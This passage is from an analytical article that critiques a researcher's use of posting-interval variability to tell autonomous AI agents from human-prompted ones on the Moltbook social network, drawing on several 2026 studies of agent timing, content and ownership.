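Tracing owners works for a few posts at a time. Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to classify thousands of accounts by when they posted. Li reasoned that an agent activated by a scheduled "heartbeat" should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. Irregular timing would therefore suggest human involvement.

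### Li's method and results

For each account, Li measured the gaps between consecutive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0, while one that posts at random times has a CoV of about 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. Li excluded comments because agents can reply immediately when another account mentions them.

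The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to 10 February. Li classified only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, which excluded 82% of the total. Most accounts were not active long enough to show a posting rhythm. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that the median account's visible activity lasted 2.48 minutes in a smaller sample from the same period.

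Of the accounts Li could classify, 15.3% were autonomous, 29.9% unclear and 54.8% human-influenced. The human-influenced group contains 5,387 accounts, just under a tenth of all accounts in the data.

These shares depend heavily on the details of the method. In an earlier version, dated 7 February, Li included accounts with only three posts and found 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and using a longer observation period.

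The supporting evidence also changed. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have owners with no followers on X, and their posts had more signs of promotion or assigned tasks. Li took this as confirmation that the CoV measures human influence. Neither link appeared in the second version, where Li argued that timing, content and ownership capture different things. Even if so, the timing measure no longer has support from the other two.

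### Where six viral themes began

Li also looked for the first appearance of six themes: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages and the phrase "my human". None began with an account in the autonomous range. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with accounts that had a CoV above 1.0. The first anti-human post came from an account with a CoV of 0.881, which falls in the unclear range, and the accounts that started the other two themes had posted too little to classify.

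This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six accounts, and only about 15% of all classified accounts counted as autonomous. A random sample of four classified accounts would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Li's second test was whether a theme survived a shutdown at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, the steepest fall of the six themes. Li concluded that people had been driving this content, because owners could not prompt their agents until they had reconnected them.

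But all six themes became less common, and Li did not explain every fall the same way. "My human" dropped from 17.2% to 4.4%, which Li attributed to a disruption of Moltbook's own topic suggestions. Cryptocurrency promotion fell by more than half on Li's keyword count, even though token minting was about to take over most of the site. Keywords such as "crypto" and "memecoin" presumably missed the short lines of code that mint tokens. A flood of minting posts would also shrink every other theme's share. That dilution probably doesn't explain the whole sevenfold fall in anti-human posts, but a passing fashion could explain much of the rest.

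The consciousness theme also shows how little can be inferred about a given post from an account's CoV. Li's earliest example, about error correction in several fields, appears to be a post by Dominus. Li thought its sophistication pointed to "careful human composition", though a language model could easily write such a post. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A program was therefore posting from the account that night, but it is still unknown who composed the post on error correction.

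### Why an autonomous agent can look irregular

A heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, but the agent may then read the feed and decide not to post. Li makes too little allowance for this.

Li does not calculate the size of this effect. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before, the number of wake-ups from one post to the next has an average of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. The CoV is the standard deviation divided by the average, or √(1−*p*). It falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups.

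Selective posting alone cannot push an agent's CoV above 1.0, but a single interruption can. An agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has an average gap of 5.9 hours and a standard deviation of 8.5 hours, so its CoV is about 1.4. It would count as human-influenced under Li's cut-offs, even if its owner had only closed a laptop for the weekend.

| Invented account | CoV | Label under Li's cut-offs |
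|---|---|---|
| Agent that posts at every four-hourly visit | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent that posts on half its visits, at random | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Agent that posts on one visit in five, at random | 0.89 | Unclear |
| Agent that posts at every visit, with one 44-hour interruption in 21 gaps | 1.4 | Human-influenced |
| Person's script that publishes the same advert every six hours | 0 | Autonomous |

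Some Moltbook agents were set up to post selectively. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every 20 minutes. Under a shared checklist, the agents were to comment on posts at every session but write a post of their own only "if inspired". Posts written this way count as autonomous. If an agent had posted at random in one session out of ten, its CoV would have been 0.95. Wilson and colleagues measured the length, style and range of the agents' writing, not its timing, so the agents' actual CoVs are unknown.

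Li's results also vary with how long the accounts were observed. For 3–6 and 7–10 February, Li classified 47.9% and 39.3% of accounts as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fortnight. The periods cover different sets of accounts, so the comparison is rough. Still, one would expect this pattern if many agents posted at a steady rhythm for a few days and were then interrupted.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Li acknowledges that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals, but argues that this would take away the operator's flexibility. Someone who only wants to advertise or mint tokens has little need for flexibility. One group of similar posts that Li presents as mostly autonomous was about minting the CLAW token. The accounts Li classified as autonomous also published a median of 11.3 posts a day, nearly twice the six that an agent would publish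 if it visited every four hours and posted once each time. Some may have had faster heartbeats, but others were probably simple scripts.

### The shutdown as a test

Neither content nor ownership supports the method, so Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate it. However, the study gives inconsistent dates for when the shutdown began. Li says that Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, but those times are 68 hours apart. The study's introduction says the shutdown began on 1 February, and counting from 17:35 that day gives 44 hours. The 31 January date may therefore be a mistake, but the analysis uses it to separate posts made before the shutdown from those made after.

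Even the shorter version is hard to believe, because several datasets contain plenty of activity from that period. Li's own data include 101 comments on 2 February from the four high-volume commenters. Four of the datasets that *MoltNet* (2026) combines include activity on both 1 and 2 February, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) began collecting comments on 2 February.

The post totals also suggest that Moltbook, which went offline to fix its security flaw, was back much sooner than Li thought. Holtz's working paper, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), counted 13,875 posts up to 11:30 UTC on 31 January. Luo and colleagues retrieved 86,497 on 2 February. If posting had stopped at 17:35 on the 31st, about 72,600 posts would have had to appear in the six hours before that, but Li puts the total for the whole day at nearly 43,000. Holtz may have missed some posts, but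 probably not enough to explain the difference. Li may have mistaken a gap in the collected data for a halt in posting, though this is a guess.

Li also gives two incompatible accounts of who came back first. In one, human-influenced accounts did, since they made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. In the other, heartbeat-driven agents "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", which Li uses to explain the high autonomous share of 3–6 February. Li carried the 36.9% over from the first version of the study, but the second version's figure for all classified accounts is 54.8%.

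The 87.7% may be a product of the method. An account that posted before the shutdown and again just after it has a gap of at least 44 hours between posts. In the Methods section, Li describes removing gaps of less than one second, to exclude duplicates, but does not mention removing this one. If Li left it in, it would have raised the CoV of every returning account. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, apart from those 44 hours, would score just over 1.0. The first accounts back would then look human-influenced whether or not people were prompting them.

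Li concedes that the study had no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted against which to check the method. Li also says that the work took less than three weeks, relied extensively on AI tools and may contain errors. The finding that many accounts posted irregularly is probably sound, but the inference from irregular posting to human influence remains untested.

### Accounts that were irregular and automated

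Later work found many accounts that don't fit Li's rule. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) timed the 100 most active accounts that were still posting or commenting in early March. The timing of 99 was irregular, with a CoV well above 0.7. Yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and 26% of all gaps were shorter than a second. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand.

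An automated account can post at irregular intervals if it posts in bursts. An agent that wakes every four hours and writes five comments within a few seconds has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 2 for the intervals between its comments, even if it always wakes on time.

This shows that irregular activity does not prove human involvement, but it is not a direct test of Li's classification. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted posts and comments together, while Li left comments out partly to avoid this problem. They also set the cut-off for irregularity at 0.7 rather than 1.0, and the hundred busiest accounts are not typical of the site.

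Lewis makes the same point more generally. Lewis accepts that regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation, but regards irregular posting as only a hint of human involvement. An agent may act off schedule because another account mentioned it, because the site limited its requests and it had to retry, or because its owner ran out of credit with the model's provider. It may also run on schedule and choose not to post.

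Lewis therefore looked for accounts that acted too fast for a person. The best example is eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging. Over eleven days it published 310 posts and 6,224 comments, an average of one comment every two and a half minutes. The gaps between its comments were under five seconds in 48% of cases and under one second in 19%. Two comments of 704 and 763 characters appeared less than a millisecond apart.

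Speed like this proves that a program sent the comments, but not that a model wrote them just then, since a program can also publish text from a queue. Another of Lewis's cases is better evidence that a model was writing at the time. An agent called void_watcher answered three comments, all about three minutes old, with three different replies that appeared within 1.1 seconds. Nobody could have prepared those replies before the comments existed, and a person would have had to write all three in about three minutes, so a model almost certainly wrote them. Even so, void_watcher's owner could have told it to answer its comments, which would make the replies human-prompted. Nearly all of its activity fell within a single session of about eight hours, which would fit an owner sitting at the computer.

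It is also unclear who set eudaemon_0's aim. The agent posted mostly about how agents could trust one another, and according to Lewis, its regular job was building a security tool for agents for its owner. As with the messaging-app posts, the owner may have told it to promote the project, or it may have raised the subject unasked.

Luo and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility. They compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 measures of topic, values, emotion and style, and found that agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen owners. This held even for agents whose owners had not written them a public description. The researchers believe that agents absorb these traits through everyday use. But they could not see the agents' private instruction files, so deliberate instructions could account for some of the resemblance.

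The general subject of eudaemon_0's posts probably came from its owner's project, but one of its best-known arguments came from another agent. Lewis traces its use of *isnād*, the Islamic practice of checking each person in a chain of transmission, to comments by AI-Noon, an agent that worked for a Muslim household. eudaemon_0 applied the idea to checking who had written and reviewed a piece of software.

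### Autonomy as a matter of degree

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of harmful content on the site, describes agents as having "delegated agency" rather than sorting them into human and autonomous. It uses this term because owners write files that specify an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent then acts within those limits without asking each time. On this view autonomy is a matter of degree. An owner who installs the default files leaves more for the agent to decide than one who writes a detailed character with a cause to promote, even if both agents post on the same heartbeat and neither owner requests a post.

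When Wilson and colleagues changed only SOUL.md, the average length of an agent's posts and comments ranged from 9 words, for a character told to speak rarely, to 261, for one meant to explain things. The average also varied with the language model, from 92 to 216 words with the default SOUL.md. 10a Labs therefore goes too far in saying that an agent's human creators determine what it believes and which topics it engages with. It also lists MEMORY.md among the files that humans write, whereas Lewis notes that agents often compile that file themselves.

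Owners' files are private, so a reader of Moltbook cannot tell how much any owner specified. The timing of posts does not reveal this either, because an agent with detailed instructions can wake at the same minute as an agent with none. Price and colleagues made no claims about who was behind the posts they studied, saying that the balance between prompting and autonomy "cannot be resolved from public traces alone".
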